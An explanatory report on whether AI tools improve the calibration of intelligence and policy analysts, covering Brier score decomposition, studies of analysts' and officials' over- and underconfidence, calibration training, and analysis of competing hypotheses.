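# Does AI assistance improve the calibration of intelligence and policy analysts?

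## What does it mean for an analyst to be well calibrated?

Intelligence analysts study information from many sources, some of it secret, and write assessments for decision-makers such as ministers, commanders and presidents. Policy analysts do similar work in ministries and research institutes, mostly from public sources. Some of their judgements concern the present, such as whether a building is a reactor, and others concern the future, such as whether a ceasefire will last the year. The evidence is nearly always incomplete, and an adversary may have planted some of it, so analysts can usually say only how likely something is.

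Agencies are now giving these analysts AI tools, including some built on language models, which are AI systems that are trained on text and answer questions in ordinary language. Such a tool might make an analyst's probabilities more accurate, or it might do little for accuracy and leave the analyst more confident in the same mistakes. Telling these outcomes apart requires a few definitions and some arithmetic.

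Analysts mostly write their probabilities in words. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, studied an unusual unit whose analysts also attached numbers. In one forecast, the analysts judged it "very unlikely [1/10]" that either of two countries would decide to start an offensive war within six months. In another, they judged it "almost certain [9/10]" that distrust between a country and an armed group would prevent a stronger alliance between them. About 16% of the unit's forecasts still had no number, because the analysts had written "could" or "might", which the researchers judged too vague to convert to numbers.

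### Likelihood and analytic confidence

Many organisations compromise between words and numbers by fixing a short list of terms and giving each a numerical range. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Intelligence Procedures*, in the edition that researchers have used in experiments, had five:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Highly likely | More than 90% |
| Likely | 60% to 90% |
| Even chance | 40% to 60% |
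| Unlikely | 10% to 40% |
| Highly unlikely | Less than 10% |

The middle bands share their edges, so a 60% judgement is both "likely" and an "even chance". The bands are also wide, so two analysts can both write "likely" when one means 62% and the other 88%.

Analysts used a second scale, with three levels, to rate their analytic confidence, or how sound they considered the basis for a judgement. High confidence required enough good information, from several kinds of collection, to support a clear judgement. Moderate confidence applied when the evidence was open to several readings, or was credible but uncorroborated. Low confidence applied when the evidence was fragmentary or came from sources of doubtful reliability.

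Analysts can give the same probability with different levels of analytic confidence, depending on the basis for their estimates. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, give the example of an analyst who puts a candidate's chance of winning an election at 50%. The analyst may have studied the race rigorously and found it even, or may know nothing about it.

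The CIA's January 2025 assessment of how the COVID-19 pandemic began shows the difference between probability and confidence. The agency judged, with low confidence, that a research-related origin was more likely than a natural one (CBS News). "More likely" put the probability above one half, while "low confidence" meant that the evidence was deficient, inconclusive or contradictory (Fortune, 2025).

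Sources disagree about how far an analyst's stated probability and confidence can reasonably differ. A 2019 paper released by National Intelligence University (2024), a US government college for intelligence staff, gives two example reports about imaginary countries. The paper calls it plausible to report with moderate confidence that Sylvania will "probably" invade Freedonia tomorrow, but nonsensical to report with low confidence that it will "almost certainly" invade. Yet Friedman and Zeckhauser describe a real briefing that combined near certainty with low confidence. In 2007 Michael Hayden, then director of the CIA, told President George W. Bush about a suspected reactor at al-Kibar in Syria. Hayden had no doubt that the site belonged to a weapons programme, but he could find no reprocessing plant and no work on a weapon, so he offered the judgement with low confidence. Bush's policy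 of pre-emption required an imminent threat, and he decided not to strike.

Friedman and Zeckhauser seem to have the stronger argument. Near-certainty can rest on general knowledge, as when a doctor who has run no tests says that a patient almost surely does not have a very rare disease. The doctor's probability may be excellent even though there is little evidence about this particular patient. Reporting a probability with a confidence level makes no sense only if "confidence" means a second estimate of the probability, but many people do read it that way. Official standards require US analysts to report both, but agencies have used different criteria for the confidence levels, and senior readers have complained of confusion. According to the National Intelligence University paper, most products appear to default to "moderate".

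Friedman and Zeckhauser propose splitting analytic confidence into three parts: how reliable the available evidence is, how wide the range of reasonable opinion is, and how much new information would probably shift the judgement. The third part affects how much an AI tool could help. If confidence is low because nobody has had time to read four hundred reports, software that searches them may help a good deal. It will help much less where the evidence does not exist or is out of reach. For example, officials told Fortune that the origin of COVID-19 may never be settled because the Chinese authorities have not cooperated.

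In research on judgement, "overconfidence" refers to an analyst's probabilities, not to the three-level confidence scale. An analyst who writes "highly likely, low confidence" can still be overconfident if the events they call highly likely happen only two times in three.

### Calibration, resolution and the Brier score

An analyst is well calibrated if the probabilities they state match how often the events happen. A single forecast can rarely be judged right or wrong. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) describes a general who gives himself a 70% chance of winning a battle and then loses it. His judgement may have been poor, or he may have been unlucky. But if we collect all the battles in which generals said 70%, we can count the victories. The generals were well calibrated if they won about 70% of them.

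Calibration is therefore a property of a set of judgements, and the set has to be fairly large. If a perfectly calibrated analyst gives each of ten unrelated events an 80% chance, there is still about a one-in-eight chance that six or fewer will happen. Someone also has to record whether each event happened, which can be hard. Mandel and Barnes found that about a fifth of the numerical forecasts in their collection had no clear outcome, usually because the analysts had not defined the event precisely enough.

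Overconfidence means stating probabilities more extreme, or ranges narrower, than one's record justifies. An analyst whose "90%" events happen 70% of the time is overconfident, and so is one whose "10%" events happen 30% of the time. Underconfidence is the opposite error, as when an analyst's "70%" events happen 90% of the time. Mandel and Barnes argue that overconfidence usually does more harm in intelligence work, though underconfidence also deprives the reader of some of what the analyst knows.

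Good calibration is of little use on its own. Suppose half the events on a list will happen, and a forecaster who knows this gives each one a 50% probability. The forecaster is perfectly calibrated, but a decision-maker learns nothing about which events to prepare for. These forecasts lack resolution, which is how far a forecaster's probabilities separate events that happen from events that do not. Many researchers call this discrimination.

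The Brier score takes in both. For each forecast, subtract the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not) from the stated probability and square the result; then average over all the forecasts. Lower is better. Zero is perfect, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores exactly 0.25. The average splits into three parts:

Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + calibration error

To work out the parts, sort the forecasts into groups by stated probability. Let *b* be the base rate, which here is the share of all the events that happened. Let *f* be the probability stated in a group, and *o* the share of that group's events that happened. Then:

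- uncertainty = *b* × (1 − *b*)
- resolution = the average of (*o* − *b*)², with each group weighted by its size
- calibration error = the average of (*f* − *o*)², weighted in the same way

Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, credit this version to Murphy (1973). They explain uncertainty as the score a forecaster would get by stating the base rate every time, so it depends only on the questions. If two people answer the same questions and get the same score, the one with better resolution must therefore have worse calibration.

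Merkle and Hartman also point to some practical difficulties. The base rate makes obvious sense for a run of similar questions, such as whether it will rain each day. On a mixed list, it depends partly on wording, since "Will the president resign?" and "Will the president stay?" are the same question with opposite answers. The large forecasting tournaments also add up the squared error over every possible outcome, "no" as well as "yes", which doubles the score on a yes-or-no question. Always forecasting 50% scores 0.5 on that scale, so readers need to know which version a study used before comparing its scores with those of another study.

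### A worked example

Suppose an analyst gives each of fifty events an 80% chance of happening and each of fifty others a 20% chance. Thirty of the first fifty happen (60%), as do twenty of the second fifty (40%).

Each 80% forecast adds (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 to the total if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. With 30 events that happened and 20 that did not, the 80% forecasts add 30 × 0.04 + 20 × 0.64 = 14. The 20% forecasts also add 14, because 20 of those events happened, at 0.64 each, and 30 did not, at 0.04 each. Dividing the sum of 28 by the hundred forecasts gives a Brier score of 0.28.

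Fifty of the hundred events happened, so the base rate is 0.5 and uncertainty is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Resolution is (0.6 − 0.5)² = 0.01 in one group and (0.4 − 0.5)² = 0.01 in the other, which averages to 0.01. Calibration error is (0.8 − 0.6)² = 0.04 in the first group and (0.2 − 0.4)² = 0.04 in the second, which averages to 0.04. Uncertainty minus resolution plus calibration error is 0.25 − 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.28, as before.

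The analyst then gets an AI aid and starts giving bolder forecasts of 90% and 10%. The sorting also improves, with events given 90% now happening 65% of the time and events given 10% happening 35% of the time. The average squared error at 90% is 0.65 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.35 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.0065 + 0.2835 = 0.29. At 10% it is 0.35 × (0.1 − 1)² + 0.65 × (0.1 − 0)² = 0.2835 + 0.0065 = 0.29, so the overall score is now 0.29.

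Uncertainty is still 0.25. Resolution is (0.65 − 0.5)² = 0.0225 in the group at 90% and (0.35 − 0.5)² = 0.0225 in the group at 10%. Calibration error is (0.9 − 0.65)² = 0.0625 in the first group and (0.1 − 0.35)² = 0.0625 in the second. The Brier score is therefore 0.25 − 0.0225 + 0.0625 = 0.29.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Stated probabilities | 80% and 20% | 90% and 10% |
| Events that happened | 60% and 40% | 65% and 35% |
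| Uncertainty | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Resolution | 0.01 | 0.0225 |
| Calibration error | 0.04 | 0.0625 |
| Brier score | 0.28 | 0.29 |

The aid supplied useful information, and resolution more than doubled, rising by 0.0125. But calibration error rose by 0.0225, so the score got worse by 0.01. The error grew because the analyst's forecasts moved ten points towards the extremes, while the observed frequencies moved only five.

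With the improved sorting, the analyst should have said 65% and 35%, which would have scored 0.2275, the best available from that sorting. Keeping the old 80% and 20% would have scored 0.25. The aid improves the score if the analyst's forecasts stay between about 12% and 88%, and worsens it if they are more extreme. Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* defines calibration error and resolution by comparisons like these. Calibration error is the score of the forecasts as issued minus their score after correction to the observed frequencies, here 0.29 − 0.2275 = 0.0625. Resolution is the score from always forecasting the base rate minus that corrected score, here 0.25 − 0.2275 = 0.0225.

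Both versions of this analyst do worse than a person who answers 50% to every question, even though the analyst clearly knows something. Similarly, Friedman concluded from a large survey of national security officials that their overconfidence had essentially cancelled out their knowledge.

Some other measures of these two sets of forecasts improve or stay the same with the aid, even though overconfidence increases. The "area under the curve", a common measure of discrimination, rises from 0.60 to 0.65. It is the chance that, given one random event that happened and one that did not, the analyst gave the higher probability to the one that happened, counting ties as half. Because it depends only on the order of the forecasts, it does not measure overconfidence. The average stated probability is 50% with or without the aid, and half the events happen, so comparing averages alone would not reveal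 the problem. Calibration error is squared, so it does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. To show the direction of the error, Mandel and Barnes also computed a signed index, which is positive for overconfidence. In the example it rises from +0.20 to +0.25.

The NATO terms would not have revealed the problem either. 80% and 90% are both "likely", and 20% and 10% are both "unlikely", so the analyst's written reports would have read the same before and after the aid was introduced. The observed 65% is also "likely", so the analyst would appear well calibrated to anyone who saw only the words.

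### Four kinds of AI help, and three kinds of result

"AI assistance" covers several different activities, and there is no reason to expect the same effect from all of them.

An AI tool may find and summarise sources, leaving the analyst to make the judgement and choose the probability. *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence* (Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of one such tool, the German deepCOM, on soldiers. DeepCOM answers typed questions with references to the underlying reports, shortens each report to between a third and a half of its length, and labels the people, places, organisations and times in it. If the tool finds relevant reports that the analyst would have missed, resolution should improve. Calibration may improve or worsen, because an analyst who has got through more material may feel justified in choosing a more extreme probability.

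A system may instead criticise a draft, pointing out a neglected hypothesis or an unsupported assumption. The analyst has already reached a view by then, and the effect depends largely on whether the criticism is convincing. Good objections could lead an overconfident analyst to give less extreme probabilities, while mild approval of a weak draft could make the analyst more overconfident.

Alternatively, the system may supply its own probability. This is the easiest arrangement to study, since researchers can score the machine's forecasts, the analyst's forecasts and any mixture of the two against the same outcomes. The analyst then has to decide how far to move towards the machine's number.

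A conversation with a chatbot can include all of this. In half an hour, an analyst might ask for background, argue about a motive, request a number and then dispute it. This is probably closest to how people use language models in ordinary work, but its effects are the hardest to interpret because two analysts with the same chatbot may get quite different kinds of help. If analysts in a trial forecast better after such conversations, that result alone does not establish which part of the exchange helped.

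The results of trials need the same care, since "more accurate", "better calibrated" and "closer to experts" are three different findings. For probabilities, more accurate means a lower Brier score or a better result on a similar measure. Better calibrated means a smaller gap between stated probabilities and how often the events happen, and a forecaster can achieve that while becoming less accurate. Suppose an analyst makes equal numbers of 90% and 10% forecasts, and the events happen 80% and 20% of the time respectively. The analyst's Brier score is 0.17. If the analyst instead says 50% for every event, the mean squared calibration error falls from 0.01 to zero, but the Brier score worsens to 0.25.

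An analyst's probabilities can also be compared with experts' probabilities instead of with outcomes. In the deepCOM experiment, Nitzl and colleagues asked soldiers for probabilities on NATO's five-band scale, and separately for their confidence on a three-level scale. They compared the answers with those of seven experienced military analysts, who had worked without the AI functions and without a time limit. The soldiers with the tool gave probabilities closer to the experts' than the soldiers without it did. This comparison is sensible when the truth is disputed, as it was here, because the questions concerned a 2017 poison gas attack in Syria of which governments gave conflicting accounts. But experts may be overconfident too. If events they rate at 90% happen 65% of the time, a novice who moves from 80% to 90% on those events matches the experts but becomes worse calibrated.

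## How well calibrated are analysts and officials without AI?

The effect of an AI aid depends partly on how good analysts' probabilities are without one, and on whether analysts are too certain or too uncertain. In the two main sets of evidence, security officials who answered survey questions were badly overconfident, while Canadian analysts who wrote real intelligence reports were accurate and somewhat underconfident.

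### A survey of nearly 2,000 officials

Jeffrey Friedman, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, ran the survey behind *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* at four defence colleges run by Canada, Norway, the United States and NATO. The 1,894 participants were experienced, and about 73% were serving military. Officers who reach the rank of colonel normally have to take a degree at such a college, where they study alongside civilians from foreign ministries and intelligence agencies. In most classes more than nine in ten students took part, which limits self-selection.

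Each participant gave the probability that each of 30 to 40 statements was true. Most statements were about present facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. A few were forecasts, such as whether Russia and Ukraine would officially declare a ceasefire by the end of 2022.

Statements that officials rated 90% likely were true 57% of the time, and those they rated 10% likely were true 32% of the time. Even when they answered 0% or 100%, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, and 68% of them scored worse than the 0.25 they would have got by always answering 50%. Picking probabilities at random would have scored about 0.335, and 16% of the officials did worse than that. Making every answer less certain would have improved the scores of 96% of the officials.

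Professional experience seems to have done little to reduce overconfidence. Friedman gave one of the surveys to 775 people recruited online, and they were about as overconfident as the officials. Volunteers in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, were much better calibrated, though on different questions. Events they put at 95% happened about 85% of the time, compared with 62% for statements the officials put at 95%.

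Friedman had some participants answer in the verbal terms that US intelligence recommends instead of percentages. The statements they called "almost certain" were true only 68% of the time, so the use of percentages does not explain the overconfidence. The emphasis on facts does not explain it either, because the officials were even more overconfident in their forecasts, although the forecasting questions may have been harder.

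Officials were also too ready to believe whatever statement they were shown. Friedman tested this by randomly reversing some questions. For example, half the participants estimated the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and half estimated the chance that ISIS had killed more. The average answers to the two versions should add up to about 100%, but across 280 questions they added up to 110%. Friedman suggests that people find it easier to imagine how a claim could be true than how it could be false. He advises officials to assign probabilities to several possibilities instead of judging one alone, which is also an aim of analysis of competing hypotheses.

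The survey included an experiment in reducing overconfidence. A randomly chosen 689 participants read a short text before they began, which took two minutes on average. It explained that earlier participants had been overconfident, showed a graph of the gap, and pointed out that almost everyone would have scored better if they had been less certain. These participants averaged a Brier score of 0.274, against 0.291 for the 643 who did not read it.

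The readers' answers were on average 23 percentage points away from 50%, compared with 28 points in the other group. Friedman attributes 91% of the improvement to this reduced certainty, so the text did little to help people tell true statements from false ones. The readers still scored worse than a person who always answers 50%. Each person took only one survey, so Friedman could not test whether the effect lasted. An AI aid for officials like these should be able to improve the score by more than the 0.017 gained from two minutes of reading.

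### Real forecasts from Canadian intelligence

Mandel and Barnes scored 1,514 forecasts that fifteen analysts made in the course of their work from March 2005 to December 2011. The analysts covered the Middle East and Africa for the Intelligence Assessment Secretariat, which writes strategic assessments for Canada's Privy Council Office and other senior officials. Two experts from outside the analysts' division judged whether the events had happened, and they agreed on 90% of the fifty forecasts that both checked.

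The results were far better than those of the survey. About 94% of the forecasts were on the correct side of 50%, and the area under the curve was 0.940, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The Brier score was 0.074, which the formula given earlier breaks down into uncertainty of 0.240, resolution of 0.182 and calibration error of 0.016. Senior analysts (area under the curve 0.951) separated events from non-events somewhat better than junior ones (0.909).

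The Canadian analysts' calibration error came mainly from underconfidence, with a signed index of −0.076. This index is roughly their average confidence minus the share of forecasts on the correct side, counting a 10% forecast as 90% confidence that the event will not happen. Since they were right 94% of the time, their average confidence must have been about 86%, compared with 78% for the officials who had not read Friedman's warning. The analysts were more confident than these officials but still underconfident, because they were right so much more often.

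Mandel and Barnes then tried recalibration, which means adjusting the probabilities by a formula afterwards. If *f* is the original forecast, the new forecast *t* is:

*t* = *f*ᵃ / (*f*ᵃ + (1 − *f*)ᵃ)

Any value of *a* above 1 moves forecasts away from 50%. The best value for these analysts was 2.2, which turns 60% into about 71%, 75% into 92%, and 90% into 99%. Using 2.2 cut the typical gap between stated probability and observed frequency (the square root of the calibration error) from 12.7 to 4.2 percentage points. The researchers chose the value of *a* using the same forecasts on which they measured the improvement, so the gain on new forecasts would probably be smaller. They also warned other agencies not to copy the adjustment without studying their own records.

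Excluding vague forecasts does not explain the good scores. When Mandel and Barnes put back the forecasts with unclear outcomes, giving them partial outcome scores, the Brier score rose only to 0.090. When they instead put back the forecasts without numbers, treating each as 50%, it rose to 0.097.

Other units may be less well calibrated, however, because this one did two things that agencies rarely do. Mandel explained in Policy Options that Barnes, who directed the division, had given its probability terms fixed numerical meanings and was already tracking outcomes when the two men met.

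A larger follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2017), used forecasts expressed in words instead of the analysts' own numbers. It collected 3,622 forecasts and translated 2,013 of them into probabilities. These were again well calibrated overall, with good discrimination and some underconfidence. The other 1,609 were too imprecise to translate, which is a serious fault in reports meant to inform decisions.

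### Why the results differ

The officials answered alone and quickly, on whatever subjects the survey raised, and Friedman presents their answers as a measure of intuition rather than finished analysis. The Canadian forecasts came from specialists, usually with postgraduate degrees, who normally consulted other experts and whose managers reviewed each forecast. Comparing the two studies therefore means comparing individuals' first impressions with an organisation's considered forecasts.

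The questions probably differed in difficulty as well. Psychologists have observed a "hard–easy effect", in which people are overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. A specialist who forecasts that two countries are very unlikely to start a war within six months may be fairly safe, while a colonel asked about oil exports or refugee numbers may have little information on which to base an answer.

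Mandel and Barnes doubt that easy questions explain their results. The median analyst was underconfident by 10.6 points on harder forecasts and 4.4 points on easier ones, the reverse of the usual pattern. In the follow-up, the key judgements that headed the reports were as accurate as the rest, so trivial forecasts had not inflated the overall accuracy. *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* also reports that the most certain forecasts, which should have been the easiest, discriminated less well than the others. But even the forecasts that the 2014 study classed as harder had an area under the curve of 0.913, so they were hard only by the standards of a very successful unit. Difficulty could still account for much of the difference between these results and the survey's.

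Mandel and Barnes prefer accountability as an explanation for the analysts' underconfidence. Analysts have to defend their judgements to managers and sceptical readers, and a confident mistake on an important question can have serious consequences. Consistent with this, the analysts were more underconfident on the forecasts that mattered most to policy. The evidence is only a correlation, though, and importance and difficulty together accounted for about an eighth of the variation in underconfidence.

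Whether analysts appear overconfident or underconfident can also depend on how their words are translated into numbers. In the Canadian unit, "almost certain" meant 90%. If 97 of every 100 events described that way happen, the analysts are underconfident by seven points, but a reader who takes the phrase to mean 99% would find them slightly overconfident. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, reviewed about a decade of the Canadian work and found that analysts were underconfident whether or not they had assigned numbers, and that accuracy dropped substantially if readers relied on their own interpretations of the words.

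In *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, Stastny and Lehner (2018) drew 99 questions from 41 American reports that expert analysts from several agencies had written together. The reports expressed their forecasts in words, so five other experienced analysts read them and inferred the probabilities.

| Inferred probability (middle of range) | Questions | Share of events that happened |
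|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19 | 21% |
| 30% | 29 | 3% |
| 50% | 22 | 9% |
| 70% | 24 | 33% |
| 90% | 5 | 60% |

The calibration error was 0.097, about six times that of the Canadian forecasts. Only about 18 of the 99 events happened, and most of the inferred probabilities were too high. This may be partly because many questions were narrower than the original statements. In a fictional example from Stastny and Lehner, a report warns of "widespread fighting" between two groups, and the question is whether clashes will kill at least a hundred of their members within one week. The report could be broadly right about the fighting and still appear to have overestimated the chance of the event.

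Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market*, raised a more basic objection. The five readers had recorded their own forecasts before they inferred the reports' forecasts, and the two sets correlated at 0.52. The calibration figures may therefore reflect the readers' forecasts as much as the reports' forecasts. This objection seems right, and it makes the study weak evidence about how well calibrated the reports were. The study is good evidence that the reports were unclear, because on 22 of the 83 questions with two or more readers, the inferred probabilities were at least 50 percentage points apart.

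### A calibration course for analysts

If analysts are miscalibrated, training is an obvious alternative to software. *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments* (Kelly and Mandel, 2024) tested a commercial online course on 70 Canadian intelligence analysts. One of the agencies involved had already used the course and wanted to know whether it worked.

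The course takes three to four hours and includes repeated quizzes with feedback and two exercises. In the first, people imagine choosing between a $1,000 prize if their answer is right and a spin of a wheel that pays $1,000 with a probability equal to their stated confidence. Anyone who prefers the wheel should lower their confidence, and anyone who prefers to bet on their answer should raise it. In the second, a "premortem", people assume their answer is wrong and think of reasons why.

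Before and after the course, the analysts answered questions about the populations of large cities. Twenty were two-choice questions, such as whether New York had more people than Tokyo, and the analysts rated their confidence in each answer from 50% to 100%. For each of another twenty, they gave a range that they were 90% sure contained a city's population.

The same people were severely overconfident when giving ranges but underconfident on two-choice questions. Over both rounds, their 90% ranges contained the true figure only about 56% of the time. On the two-choice questions, they were right about 78% of the time but expressed only about 66% confidence. Kelly and Mandel had expected overconfidence on both tasks, because nobody would hold the analysts to account for a quiz. The underconfidence suggests that analysts are not cautious only because they are accountable for a particular judgement,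 although caution learned at work might carry over to a quiz.

After the course, the analysts' overconfidence on the ranges fell sharply, but they became more underconfident on the two-choice questions. Their accuracy on these questions fell from 80% to 76%, a change that could have been chance. Because their underconfidence grew even though their accuracy fell, their stated confidence must have dropped by more than four points.

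The analysts became less confident on both the range questions and the two-choice questions. If they had learned to recognise how much they knew, they would have widened their ranges but become more confident on the two-choice questions. Analysts who improved more on one task also did not tend to improve more on the other, though twenty questions per task measure each person only roughly.

The course may explain this, because it emphasized overconfidence, told people to start with extremely wide ranges, and had them look for reasons they were wrong. The study had no untrained comparison group, so practice or the passage of time may also have contributed to the changes. But practice alone does not obviously explain why people who were already too cautious became even more cautious.

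Friedman's two-minute text worked much as the course did. It improved the officials' scores because nearly all of them had started out too certain. Mandel and Tetlock had warned in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* (2018) that agencies treat overconfidence as the only error worth correcting, and that general warnings against it could produce underconfidence.

### The starting point matters for an AI aid

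An aid that makes analysts more confident will improve the calibration of underconfident analysts, unless it pushes them too far, and worsen that of overconfident ones. The table below gives the average Brier score for statements initially given a 90% probability. The first row uses the officials' actual result, and the second uses a hypothetical underconfident analyst whose 90% forecasts come true 97% of the time.

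| | Left at 90% | Raised to 100% | Lowered to 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials (57% true) | 0.354 | 0.430 | 0.246 |
| Underconfident analyst (97% true) | 0.034 | 0.030 | 0.166 |

These changes involve no new information about the events. An AI tool that also supplied useful evidence could improve resolution enough to outweigh some harm to calibration.

Researchers who test such a tool therefore need to measure people's calibration without it, preferably on more than one kind of question. The course would have looked very effective if Kelly and Mandel had used only the ranges, and harmful if they had used only the two-choice questions. Averaging the two tasks would also have misled them. The average bias fell from 0.21 to 0.01, which looks almost perfect only because overconfidence on one task offset underconfidence on the other.

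## Does analysis of competing hypotheses improve analysts' judgements?

Long before language models existed, intelligence agencies used structured analytic techniques, which are written procedures meant to make an analyst's reasoning explicit and less biased. In 2004, after the September 2001 attacks and the mistaken assessment of Iraq's weapons, Congress told US agencies to use such techniques. One of the best known is analysis of competing hypotheses, or ACH. The analyst rates how well each item of evidence fits each hypothesis in a table, then favours the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. American and British official handbooks recommend ACH, and several experiments have compared people who used it with people who did not. Their results give some idea of what to expect from newer aids such as language models.

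### The eight steps

Richards Heuer (1999), in *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, a chapter of his book *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, describes the method he developed at the CIA. He thought that most analysts pick the answer that seems likeliest, look for evidence that supports it, and stop when they find some. The trouble is that the same evidence often supports other answers too. A high temperature tells a doctor that a patient is ill, but says little about which illness it is. ACH makes the analyst compare all the answers at once:

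1. List the possible hypotheses, preferably with colleagues who see the problem differently.
2. List the evidence and arguments, including assumptions and anything one would expect to see but has not seen.
3. Draw a table with the hypotheses as columns and the evidence as rows. Work along each row, marking whether the item is consistent with each hypothesis.
4. Reconsider the hypotheses, and delete evidence that does not help to choose between them.
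5. Work down the columns and rank the hypotheses, trying to disprove them. The one with the least evidence against it is probably the likeliest.
6. Check how far the ranking depends on a few items that could be wrong or misleading.
7. Report how likely all the hypotheses are, not only the favourite.
8. Name future events that would suggest the judgement is wrong.

Heuer's example is whether Iraq would retaliate after the United States bombed its intelligence headquarters in 1993. He invented the evidence for it. The table below shows four of his six items of evidence, rated C for consistent, I for inconsistent or II for very inconsistent. Later versions of ACH score a C as 0, an I as −1 and a II as −2.

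| | No retaliation | Minor terrorist attacks | Major terrorist attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saddam Hussein says he will not retaliate | C | C | C |
| Iraq would not want to provoke another US attack (assumption) | C | C | I |
| Radio broadcasts to Iraqi agents increase | I | C | C |
| Not retaliating would be an unacceptable loss of face (assumption) | II | C | C |
| Score | −3 | 0 | −1 |

Minor attacks score highest. The first row makes no difference, because Saddam might say the same thing whatever he intended, so the analyst would delete it at step 4. At step 6 the analyst would check the last row carefully, because it has the most influence and is only an assumption. Without it, "no retaliation" would rise to −1, the same score as a major attack.

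### Where the table departs from Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising probabilities given new evidence. It multiplies each hypothesis's prior probability (its probability before the new evidence) by the chance of seeing that evidence if the hypothesis is true. It then divides each result by the sum of the results, so that the new probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose an analyst starts with 90% on one hypothesis and 10% on the only alternative. A report then arrives that had a 30% chance of appearing if the first hypothesis is true and a 60% chance if the second is. In an ACH table, the analyst would probably mark the report as inconsistent with the first hypothesis and consistent with the second. The scores would be −1 and 0, which puts the second hypothesis ahead. Bayes' rule gives a different answer:

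P(first hypothesis | report) = (0.9 × 0.3) / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.6) = 0.27 / 0.33 ≈ 0.82

The report should lower the first hypothesis from 90% to about 82%, which still makes it more than four times as likely as the second. Putting the second hypothesis ahead would take four independent reports of the same strength. ACH gets the ranking wrong here because its table has no place for the prior, which is often a base rate. If the analyst had started at 50% for each hypothesis, Bayes' rule would have put the first at 33%, and the two methods would have agreed on the ranking.

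ACH also ignores supporting evidence. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) gives an example with five items of evidence, each rated from +2 (very consistent with the hypothesis) to −2 (very inconsistent). Hypothesis A gets ratings of 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2, while B gets 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1. ACH counts only the negative ratings, so it favours B, which scores −1 to A's −2. Suppose that the five possible ratings, from +2 down to −2, mean a 90%, 70%, 50%, 30% and 10% chance of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true. If the items are independent and the two hypotheses were equally likely at the start, Bayes' rule gives A a probability of about 71%.

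Heuer argued for ignoring supporting evidence because it can never prove a hypothesis, whereas one inconsistent item may be enough to reject it. Mandel and colleagues reply that this holds for universal claims such as "all swans are white", which a single black swan refutes. Intelligence hypotheses mostly concern particular cases, such as whether one country is building a weapon, and a single report can seldom rule them out.

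The tally also depends on how readily an analyst uses the stronger rating, so analysts who agree about the evidence can reach different conclusions. Suppose three analysts agree that five items are mildly inconsistent with A, for a score of −5, and that three items are more seriously inconsistent with B. The first rates all three items −2, for a total of −6, and prefers A. The second rates two of them −2 and one −1, and gets a tie. The third rates each of them −1, for a total of −3, and prefers B.

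Heuer foresaw some of this. He called the count of inconsistencies a rough ranking, told analysts to make the final judgement themselves rather than take it from the table, and suggested they could write in each cell the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis were true. An analyst who did that and added a prior for each hypothesis would have most of what a Bayesian calculation needs. But the versions agencies teach mostly use the simpler ratings.

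### A trial with fifty British analysts

Mandel and colleagues randomly divided 50 British intelligence analysts, who had an average of 14 months' experience, into two equal groups. One group took their organisation's half-day course on ACH and then used its eight steps on a test problem. The other group worked on the problem however they liked and took the course afterwards.

The problem concerned a man captured at random in an imaginary region with four tribes. The Acanda made up 5% of the population, the Bango 20%, the Conda 30% and the Dengo 45%. The analysts learned twelve of the man's characteristics, such as that he used social media and did not practise a religion, and how common each was in each tribe. If the characteristics are independent, Bayes' rule gives an 8% chance that he is Acanda, 15% Bango, 46% Conda and 31% Dengo. Someone who ignored the sizes of the tribes but did the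 arithmetic perfectly would narrowly choose the Acanda, the least likely tribe.

The ACH group's probabilities were off by 26 percentage points on average, and the other group's by 21. Random guesses would have been off by 33. The difference between the groups could easily be due to chance, since its 95% confidence interval ran from 2 points in ACH's favour to 11 points against it. So the trial is weak evidence that ACH did harm, but fairly good evidence that it did not help much on this problem.

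The man belonged to exactly one tribe, so the four probabilities should have added up to 100%. On average they added up to 177% in the ACH group and 154% in the other group, though this difference could also be due to chance. When the analysts gave only the probabilities that he came from a friendly or a hostile tribe, the totals were close to 100% in both groups. They seem to have overestimated the probability of each tribe when they considered it separately, much as Friedman's officials were too ready to believe whatever statement they were shown.

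ACH did help analysts judge how useful each fact was for identifying the man's tribe. Usefulness ratings correlated at 0.68 with a mathematical measure of usefulness in the group that used ACH, against 0.17 in the group that did not use it. But ACH users who were better at rating the facts were not noticeably more accurate about the tribes, whereas better raters in the other group were. Mandel and colleagues had not expected this and want someone to repeat the test. They speculate that ACH makes people look closely at each piece of evidence but gives them a poor way to combine the evidence.

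*The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) examines the written work of the same 50 analysts. Because it uses the same experiment, it adds no independent evidence about accuracy, but it does show how the analysts worked.

| | ACH group | Other group |
|---|---|---|
| Listed all twelve facts | 92% | 68% |
| Considered how useful the facts were | 80% | 32% |
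| Tested how sensitive the conclusion was | 60% | 4% |
| Used the sizes of the tribes | 12% | 52% |
| Chose the right tribe as likeliest | 36% | 33% |

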